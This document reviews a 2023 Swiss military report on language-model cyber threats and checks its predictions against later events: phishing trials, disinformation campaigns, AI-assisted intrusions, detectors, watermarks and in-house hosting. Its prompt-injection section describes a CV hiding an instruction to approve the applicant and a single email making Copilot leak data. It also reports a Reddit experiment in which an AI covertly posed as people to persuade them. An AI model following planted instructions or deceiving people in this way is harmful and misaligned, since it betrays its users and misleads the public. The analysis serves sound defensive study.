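The report's main precedent was a 2022 experiment in which a Swiss AI influencer let a model post on the message board 4chan while posing as several people. The report treated the experiment as unethical and deliberately did not cite it directly. The experiment showed that even a model with 6 billion parameters could pass as human, but 4chan is an easy place to do so because it is anonymous, in English, and full of short, abusive posts.

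Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a harder test between November 2024 and March 2025, secretly posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model adopted personas, including that of a trauma counsellor, and tailored some replies to what it could infer about the other person. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user voiced a suspicion that the comments came from a machine. Reddit users and the forum's moderators condemned the experiment, and the university said that the researchers would not publish the study. The experiment supports the claim about personas, although again only in English.

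Real operations have used the same abilities with less success. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that used its models to write posts, translate or invent commenters. None had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. A model makes text easy to produce, but an operator still needs accounts that people follow and platforms do not delete. In Switzerland, the telecommunications company Swisscom (2026) added hybrid warfare, which includes disinformation, to its annual list of threats for the first time. This reflects growing concern, but a large campaign by artificial Swiss personas writing in dialect remains conjecture.

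The second route to disinformation in the report is "search engine vectoring". Chatbots with web search might learn from users' feedback which results are good, and an attacker who controls many accounts could then upvote a false answer. Kucharavy and colleagues imagined a user searching for a common tool and getting a version that contains malware. Their evidence was an analogy with ordinary search, where sellers already manipulated rankings for profit.

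Researchers have since documented manipulation through web pages instead of feedback. A Moscow-based network known as Pravda published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, a volume that its small human readership does not explain. In March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. A study in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* later that year found that only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on questions that better sources had barely covered.

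The two results are compatible if NewsGuard chose claims that few reliable sites had discussed. In that case, Switzerland would be more vulnerable than a large country, because a local dispute in one canton attracts few reliable articles and a hostile network could easily publish more. Careless websites can do similar harm, as with the chatbots' faulty voter guides.

Criminals in Switzerland also manipulate ordinary search results. BACS reports that they push fraudulent banking pages up the rankings, and that one malicious search result led to a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. The harm is close to what Kucharavy's team imagined, but it doesn't require a chatbot or its feedback.

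### Phishing

A phishing message tricks its reader into handing over passwords, payment details or access. Before language models, criminals had to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and researching a single target for a spear-phishing attack. Kucharavy and colleagues predicted that models would remove this trade-off by tailoring a message to each recipient at almost no cost. An attacker could also react to events, for example by offering remote support during a Microsoft 365 outage. As evidence, the report cited successful phishing by people, such as the 2020 attack on Twitter, but no trials of AI-written emails.

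Researchers have since run controlled trials of spear phishing by language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in the email they received.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
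| Fully automated with AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI tool gathered information about each target by itself and built a profile before writing. With about 25 people per group, the margin of error around 54% is roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points. The sample is therefore too small to show that AI and experts are equally good, but the gap between both and generic phishing is too large to be chance. Since the experts did just as well, the gap reflects personalisation, and the advantage of AI for attackers is that it is cheaper.

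*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a much larger trial with a similar result. Among 9,000 people at a university, AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

Swiss statistics show the effect less clearly. BACS's *Anti-Phishing Bericht 2024* (2025) counted 10,007 phishing websites in 2023 and 20,872 in 2024, and 63.9% of the 2024 sites abused Swiss brands. But the office found 15% fewer sites in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier (7,969 against 9,355). These counts are a poor measure of AI's influence, because one website can serve any number of emails and better emails do not require more websites. Crude mass mailings also continued. In late 2025, fake messages from parcel services and the public transport pass SwissPass still accounted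 for about 40% of phishing addresses.

The content of the attacks changed more than their number. The NCSC describes emails that told pensioners about an unclaimed pension balance, and a working imitation of a Swisscom shop where each visitor had 8,517 loyalty points to spend. The office's assessment of AI's role also changed quickly. save.ch's *More targeted, more complex, more sophisticated*, a review of the office's 2025 figures, found AI "not yet as dominant as one might expect". In March 2026 the NCSC wrote that attackers tailored their attacks with AI "in some cases". By August, its *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026) said they used it "systematically". These assessments are informed impressions rather than measurements, because the office depends heavily on reports from the public, who often cannot tell whether a machine wrote a message.

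Kucharavy and colleagues added two refinements. In the first, an attacker fine-tunes a model on click rates, much as OpenAI tuned ChatGPT on people's ratings, so that each campaign improves the next. This is technically plausible, and mass mailings would provide plenty of clicks to learn from. None of the Swiss reports describes a case of this.

In the second, an attacker takes over a mailbox and has a model write replies that fit the conversations already in it. Attacks of this kind in which people write the replies are common and growing. In the second half of 2025, the NCSC received 73 reports of altered invoices, up from 49 a year earlier. The criminals had usually searched a hacked mailbox for orders and bills first. One such fraud brought in 1.5 million francs. In 2026 the NCSC also recorded more thefts of Microsoft 365 accounts, which attackers used for further phishing. Neither NCSC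 report says that a model wrote the follow-up messages, although this would be an obvious way to use one.

### Malicious and insecure code

The report describes two threats from generated code. Attackers who could not otherwise write malware may generate it, and honest programmers may accept a flawed suggestion.

On the first threat, Kucharavy and colleagues conceded that models wrote worse code than security professionals, but thought it was still good enough for a beginner to assemble simple attacks and learn from them. As proof that beginners can do serious damage, they cited WannaCry, a program that spread around the world in 2017, encrypting victims' files and demanding payment. WannaCry is a poor example because, although an amateurish flaw allowed a researcher to stop it, the American and British governments attributed it to North Korean state hackers. The better evidence came from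 OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4, in which users obtained malware by inventing a legitimate purpose for it. The model could also point out weaknesses in existing code.

Anthropic has since documented both kinds of attacker. In August 2025 it described a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but apparently could not write its more difficult parts unaided. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for 80–90% of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a small number of which succeeded. These operators were already skilled and used the model to save labour. The 2023 analysis concentrated on unskilled attackers and covered this use only briefly.

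On 24 November 2026 the NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) announced the first confirmed attacks on Swiss organisations carried out with the help of an AI agent. They affected at least two sectors, including operators of critical infrastructure, and every known attack succeeded. The true success rate may be lower, since victims are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The cases confirm that AI helps attackers, but the office has not said who was responsible, so it is unclear whether any of them were unskilled.

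The report warned that language models could give honest programmers insecure code because the models learn from old code. Old code has had more time to spread from question-and-answer sites into other projects, so it appears often in the training data, and it is more likely to contain known flaws or need outdated components. Kucharavy and colleagues based this warning on reasoning, although a measurement of insecure generated code already existed. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues had the programming assistant GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs for security-sensitive tasks, and about 40% were vulnerable.

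Four years later the proportion was no lower. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, and 45% of the solutions contained a known type of flaw. Newer models wrote code that ran more reliably but was hardly more secure. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, and it chose tasks in which a flaw was likely, so the 45% does not apply to all generated code. It did not give human programmers the same tasks for comparison, and the result predates the much stronger models of 2026. The result does suggest that security had not improved automatically with programming skill, perhaps because users notice at once when a program fails to run but may never notice that it is insecure.

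### Prompt injection

The last of the nine threats, which the report called "execution flow control hijacking", is known to researchers as prompt injection. An attacker places text in a model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction. Kucharavy and colleagues compared this with SQL injection, a classic attack on databases. In that attack, a website pastes the name a user enters into a command written in the database language SQL, and the attacker enters text that the database reads as the end of the name and the start of a new command. In a language model, the user's text is the command, so the report called these models "giant piles of potential vulnerabilities".

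The 2023 report's examples were jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. The more dangerous form of attack involves a third person. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (United Kingdom National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to assess a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction.

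David C considers the comparison with SQL dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix would work. Programmers can send a database the command and the user's data separately, in a parameterised query, and the database will then never execute the data. A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the recruiter's question and the CV all reach it as one series of tokens. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to ignore instructions there, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. He therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that a stranger can persuade to use the powers its employer gave it.

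The criticism applies to the analogy more than to the report's conclusion. Kucharavy and colleagues had already written that no one could guarantee to block every such prompt. But they blamed the models' "probabilistic, non-discrete nature". David C's explanation is better, because a model that always chose the most likely token would involve no chance and could still follow the hidden sentence in the CV every time.

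A chatbot can do more damage if it can read email and open files, because it can then leak their contents as well as mislead its user. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. The 2023 report had warned that intruders could use the same product to find confidential documents in seconds, but it assumed that they would first need to steal a password.

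### The other threats and the role of open models

There is less evidence for the remaining four threats. Models can leak memorised text, and Kucharavy and colleagues feared that filters would miss private information in Swiss dialects and that attackers could use Swiss terms to search for it. Staff could also give secrets away by typing them into a chatbot, a risk the NCSC still warned about in October 2026. Chatbots with web search might find sensitive documents left unprotected online. Intruders might use models to forge plausible entries in official databases, such as a false past for an undercover agent. Chatbots posing as admirers on dating apps might coax soldiers into revealing their location. This last threat had real precedents, including the tracking of Norwegian units through a dating app's distance display, but none involved a language model. The use of models to forge records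 or to coax soldiers on dating apps remains conjecture.

Models that people can run on their own machines make all of these attacks easier to hide, though they are not themselves one of the nine threats. The report expresses particular concern about LLaMA, a family of models by Meta whose parameters had just leaked on 4chan. According to Meta, a version with about 13 billion parameters matched GPT-3, and it could run on a single consumer graphics card. The leak gave a capable model to a community that already ran harassment campaigns and had seen in 2022 how well a model could impersonate people.

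Meta's later decision to release such models openly mattered more than the leak. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was probably using altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers to write its articles. The two cases involving Claude show that attackers can also use closed models. But Anthropic could discover those attackers and close their accounts, which no company can do when attackers run the model on their own computers.

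## The recommendations and what became of them

Kucharavy and colleagues proposed countermeasures for each of the nine threats. Most rest on a few ideas: recognise machine-written text, keep confidential data inside the organisation, keep language models out of critical systems, and rely on ordinary security for the rest. They had the least to offer against chatbots that manipulate soldiers on dating apps. The only remedies they saw were education or a total ban on such apps, and they thought a ban unrealistic because Swiss soldiers also have civilian lives and can use whatever apps they like.

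### Detecting generated text

The report called detectors "of prime importance" against disinformation but also gave good reasons to doubt them. A typical detector is itself a language model, fine-tuned to tell generated texts from human ones. It works fairly well on text from the models and simple prompts it saw in training, but an attacker can evade it with an elaborate prompt or a fine-tuned model. Kucharavy and colleagues also expected detectors to lose their value against phishing as honest office workers began to write with language models too, since correctly identifying an email as machine-written may then not show whether it is fraudulent.

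The Campus later helped test these doubts. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, found that no detector they tried was ready for use on short, news-like posts. General-purpose detectors look for unusually predictable text, and an attacker can defeat them by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more varied. A detector trained specifically for such posts coped with unfamiliar models and attacks but failed on unfamiliar human writing. All the texts were in English, and the varied spelling of written Swiss German could well make detection harder.

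False alarms matter because most posts on a social network come from people. The study set its detectors to flag at most 5% of human texts by mistake. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts could catch all 100 and still flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so people would have written about five out of six flagged posts.

The report's alternative was watermarking, in which the developer hides a statistical pattern in the text. In one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, differently for each token, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A 200-token text without a watermark will have about 100 green tokens, and the probability of it having 140 or more by chance is less than one in ten million. A 50-token post with the same proportion, 35 green tokens, is much weaker evidence, because chance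 alone produces at least that many about 0.3% of the time.

Watermarking has since come into use. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that it had tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers without a noticeable loss of quality. However, Kucharavy and colleagues had raised two objections that still hold. Malicious developers will not add a watermark, and another model can remove one by rephrasing the text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave out the watermarking step, so the method is of little use against an operation like CopyCop, which probably ran its own altered models.

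### Keeping data in

Kucharavy and colleagues suggested that federal offices host their own model and block outside ones, to stop staff from typing secrets into chatbots. The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei) now argues for an internal system. Its plan for carrying out the administration's 2025 AI strategy, the *Umsetzungsplan KI-Teilstrategie*, includes an evaluation of how to offer one generative AI system to all federal offices. The candidates include an assistant under development at the federal IT office and the open Swiss model Apertus. The Chancellery expects that without an internal system, employees will use services such as ChatGPT anyway, with a high risk of disclosing official secrets. This suggests that the administration had not effectively blocked outside chatbots, and none of the plan's eight measures would do so. There is no evidence that the Chancellery took the idea of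 an internal system from the 2023 report.

Progress has been slow. The government took note of the plan in December 2025 and put off the funding until the following spring, according to the Bundesrat's *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025). In September 2026, Swiss IT Magazine's *Bundesverwaltung streicht wegen knapper Mittel zwei von sechs KI-Massnahmen* reported that only two million francs were available and that the number of measures had fallen from eight to six. The plan sets no deadline for any of them.

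Meanwhile, individual offices started AI projects on their own. The Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK) counted more than 100 in *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025) and warned of "shadow IT", meaning systems that staff set up outside approved infrastructure. The 2023 report did not discuss this risk of hosting. An office that runs its own chatbot keeps its data away from OpenAI but has to maintain and secure another server. According to Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026), the government wants to automate more consultations between offices, case checks and back-office work, which may increase the amount of data at risk.

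Parliament already has its own assistant, PIA. Members first had access to it in the 2026 autumn session, according to Inside IT's *Bund gibt Einblicke in die Arbeit der Parlaments-KI* (2026). Netzwoche's *Wie die Parlamentsdienste KI sicher nutzbar machen* (2026) presents it as a way to use AI without giving up control of sensitive data.

Defence organisations have the strongest reasons to host their own models. Swissinfo's *Swiss defence firm RUAG to rely entirely on Swiss AI* describes LLARA, an in-house chatbot at RUAG, which maintains the army's equipment. The company plans to give LLARA a new model from the Lausanne start-up Giotto.AI that can run offline. Simon Müller, the head of the army's cyber command, told Swiss television that the army needs its own models because it often handles classified information, which it cannot send to a cloud service or a public model.

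Apertus, a language model developed by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, makes hosting easier. Allen (2025) reported on its launch in *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*. It comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its developers also published its training data and code, as the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* explains. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller version takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming graphics card like the one the 2023 report discussed, priced at about $1,600. The larger version takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs several data-centre cards.

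The developers also tried to reduce the leaks that worried Kucharavy's team. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, they removed personal data from the training text and took steps to prevent memorisation. One step, described in their 2025 technical report, was to leave a small share of the tokens out of the loss during training. The model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage, so it tends to diverge from the original text when it starts to reproduce it. In 2023 Kucharavy and colleagues had written that no known approach could discourage memorisation.

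Apertus has found users, but it is not a full substitute for the best commercial models. The canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version for in-house translation. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported four million downloads as well as weaknesses on key tasks. The Bern University of Applied Sciences recommends that public bodies try Apertus in pilot projects, but the university's *Open Source AI* also describes a trade-off, since full digital sovereignty rules out the best models. An office that only wants to keep its data on its own machines gives up less, because it can run a foreign open-weight model there.

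Hosting the model in-house keeps the data from an outside provider, but colleagues without the right clearance might still see it. If the assistant looks up internal documents for each question, ordinary software can check which ones the employee may read. If the office has instead fine-tuned the model on those documents, their contents are in the parameters, and no such check is possible. The report's rule against training on non-public information therefore applies inside an organisation too.

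### Keeping models out

As a first step against prompt injection, Kucharavy and colleagues wanted to "fully prohibit" conversational agents in the control or diagnosis of critical physical systems, such as power stations. The ban would also cover any environment where access to critical non-public information is a concern.

Industry did not adopt such a ban. Siemens, for example, sells an assistant that writes code for factory machine controllers and helps staff diagnose faults. Official advice is also less strict than the report's. In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They advised against letting language models make safety decisions, but accepted other uses if people supervise the system and it can fail safely. An executive at RUAG who spoke to Swissinfo about LLARA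 imagined soldiers one day sitting in a tank and talking to a chatbot.

The report's reason for caution still holds, because nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. But a total ban treats very different uses alike. An assistant that explains an error message can mislead an engineer, while an agent that can open a valve may cause an accident before anyone notices. The ban on diagnosis was probably too broad, but the ban on control is still sensible wherever a wrong command could cause serious harm.

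The second half of the ban also conflicts with the advice to federal offices. Kucharavy and colleagues imagined an office's own chatbot with search functions like Bing's, and such a tool is most useful when it can read internal documents. Müller's distinction is more practical, because it depends on who controls the model.

For companies that would use language models anyway, the report recommended formal query verification. Suppose a school's chatbot turns questions into database commands. A separate program can check each command and allow only those that read from permitted tables. An attacker may get the model to write a command that deletes the list of students, but the program will reject it. This is a stronger defence than training the model to refuse, although the model can still misread a question or reveal a permitted record to the wrong person. The report also suggested that cyber-insurers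 add controls on language models to their checklists.

### Ordinary precautions

Several of the recommendations would be useful even if nobody used language models for attacks. Kucharavy and colleagues wanted organisations to log how staff use AI tools and look for anomalies, because an intruder with a stolen password could search all of a victim's documents in seconds. Logs can reveal such a search, but, as the authors pointed out, a human reviewer would see the alert too late. The system would have to block the account automatically.

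The report recommended guarding against falsified records by keeping offline backups in another location and regularly comparing them with the live database. This works whether a person or a machine wrote the false entry, so it avoids the weaknesses of detectors. It fails if the forger changes a record before the first backup, because both copies then contain the same false entry.

The report recommended red-teaming, or attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses, against several threats. It called for a study of what existing models could reveal about Swiss defence, and for tests of AI search engines for exposed documents. According to the report, the only remedy for information already inside a published model is to make it irrelevant, for instance by changing a leaked password. The report also proposed planting false information for future web crawls to collect, which could mislead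 honest readers too.

The Cyber-Defence Campus report often recommended user education but expected little from it alone, since successful phishing had shown its limits. It compared chatbots to browsers that embarrassed people by suggesting previously visited websites, and expected users to learn eventually what not to type. The Chancellery considers current training insufficient to spread AI skills throughout the federal administration and plans separate courses for different groups of staff, with special attention to managers.

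### Removing dangerous abilities

Kucharavy and colleagues wrote that it is "impossible to remove existing capabilities in published models", and that LLaMA and similar models would remain able to help unskilled attackers. This is correct for copies that people have already downloaded, because a developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one. The report's list of published models wrongly includes Google's PaLM. Google never released PaLM's parameters, so it could still change or withdraw the model.

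Developers have more influence before they publish a model, because they can choose its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject but hardly harmed their other abilities. The missing knowledge was hard to restore by fine-tuning.

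Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out because they are closely connected to ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw has most of the skills needed to exploit one.

The report also suggested influencing future models by planting faulty attack scripts where developers would collect training data. This might have hindered the models of 2023, whose users had to find the faults themselves, but a modern agent can run a script and correct it if it fails.

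### Why the trend analysis failed

Kucharavy and colleagues also tried to measure which technologies were on the rise. They chose nine terms, including "Attention", "Transformer Model" and "Fine-Tuning", and tracked them in Google searches and in OpenAlex, a database of scientific papers. They assumed that the attention a technology receives indicates how soon people will use it and how fast it will develop.

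Many of the terms had other meanings. People who search for "attention" are rarely interested in neural networks, and a "transformer" is also an electrical device. The more specific terms gave better results. Searches for "self-attention", for example, rose about a year after the Transformer paper. But that delay shows another problem, which is that searches by the general public lag behind technical advances. The authors also suspected that technically minded users were moving from Google to Bing.

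They hoped that citations would show what specialists were working on. However, OpenAlex had no category for several of the terms, and it added new papers so slowly that recent citation counts appeared to fall. They therefore divided each count by the total number of citations that week. This corrects for the delay only if papers on every subject arrive equally late, and they found that it did not fully solve the problem. The count for "neural language model" also fell while the technology flourished, apparently because researchers had begun to use narrower terms such as "Transformer".

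The report concluded that new monitoring tools were needed that would combine several classifications of research, allow for late data, recognise different names for the same technology and separate unrelated uses of a word. These requirements are sensible, but they do not address a flaw in the test. The nine terms came from experts who already knew which technologies had succeeded, so even perfect curves for these terms would not have shown that the method could pick out the next success from hundreds of candidates.

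Members of the same team soon tried using language models for this work. In *LLMs Perform Poorly at Concept Extraction in Cyber-security Research Literature* (2023), Würsch and colleagues had models extract important concepts from research papers. The extracted concepts represented the field poorly, and the team found simpler software that extracts nouns more promising.

### Language models as a defence

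The report's main omission is the use of language models by defenders. Kucharavy and colleagues suggested training models to find flaws in generated code, but only in one sentence. They treated GPT-4's ability to list a program's weaknesses as help for attackers, but the same list would help the program's owner fix the flaws before anyone exploits them.

In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Defenders have the advantage of access to their own code, but they must distribute each repair, and an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has not yet repaired.

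The Campus soon took a broader view. When the procurement office armasuisse announced the 2024 book in *Study results on threats and impacts of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), it stated that language models also make it possible to combat attacks more efficiently. The book has a chapter on their "dual role" in threats and defences. In its annual report for 2025, the Cyber-Defence Campus (2026) listed more than 50 academic papers, on subjects including language models and security tests, and work with students on automated security testing. The Campus also reported numerous flaws to software and device makers, but did not attribute any of these finds to a language model.

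The Campus's best-documented application is for training people rather than protecting computers. Sommer and Ballerstedt (2026), in *The Swiss Armed Forces and armasuisse*, describe NJÖRD, a tool that writes fictional news-agency messages for military exercises. The messages are meant to influence participants' decisions, and staff previously spent days writing them by hand. The Campus tested four open models in ten languages, including French and Estonian, on a scenario with 73 events that each needed roughly five to thirty messages. An officer reports that the tool produces hundreds of good messages in minutes, in English and three of Switzerland's national languages. IBM is developing the prototype into a finished product.

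NJÖRD uses language models to produce convincing false news cheaply in many languages, which the 2023 report treated as their most dangerous ability. The models also tend to invent details. In one sample message, the user entered a short note about radar interference across Europe, and the tool added technical errors and overloaded connections as the main causes. Such inventions make the story richer in an exercise but would be dangerous in a real situation report.

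### The 2024 book and other uses of the report

The report's most direct successor is the peer-reviewed, open-access book *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), edited by Kucharavy and colleagues. More than 30 experts worked on it from April to December 2023. Its 27 chapters follow the report's order, covering how the models work, then threats, forecasts and countermeasures. Six of the nine threats have a chapter each, several by specialists from companies such as Sophos and Kudelski Security. The other three, falsified records, the tracking of soldiers and help for unskilled attackers, have no chapter of their own.

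The book expands the countermeasures most, from short paragraphs after each threat in the report to eight chapters, which cover detectors, on-site hosting, red-teaming and security standards, among other subjects. Insurance, which the report mentioned only in passing, also has its own chapter. The opening chapter repeats much of the report's explanation almost word for word but revises its account of model growth. In March 2023, Kucharavy and colleagues wrote that a shortage of training data had halted the growth of models. In the book, Kucharavy describes the growth as continuing, except where developers had chosen smaller and more practical models.

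Florian Schütz, the director of the Federal Office for Cybersecurity, wrote one of the book's forewords. He says the book contributes to both measure four of the National Cyberstrategy, which covers the analysis of trends, risks and dependencies, and the defence ministry's monitoring of trends. His foreword is about the book, not the 2023 report, and does not show that any office adopted a particular recommendation.

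The report has had a modest academic audience, with one citation index listing 17 works that cited it by July 2025. Its explanation of language models may have spread further within armasuisse. In their article on NJÖRD, Sommer and Ballerstedt explain that AI does not distinguish between letters, words or sentences as people do. This closely resembles a sentence on the report's second page, although they could also have found it in the book, which repeats it.
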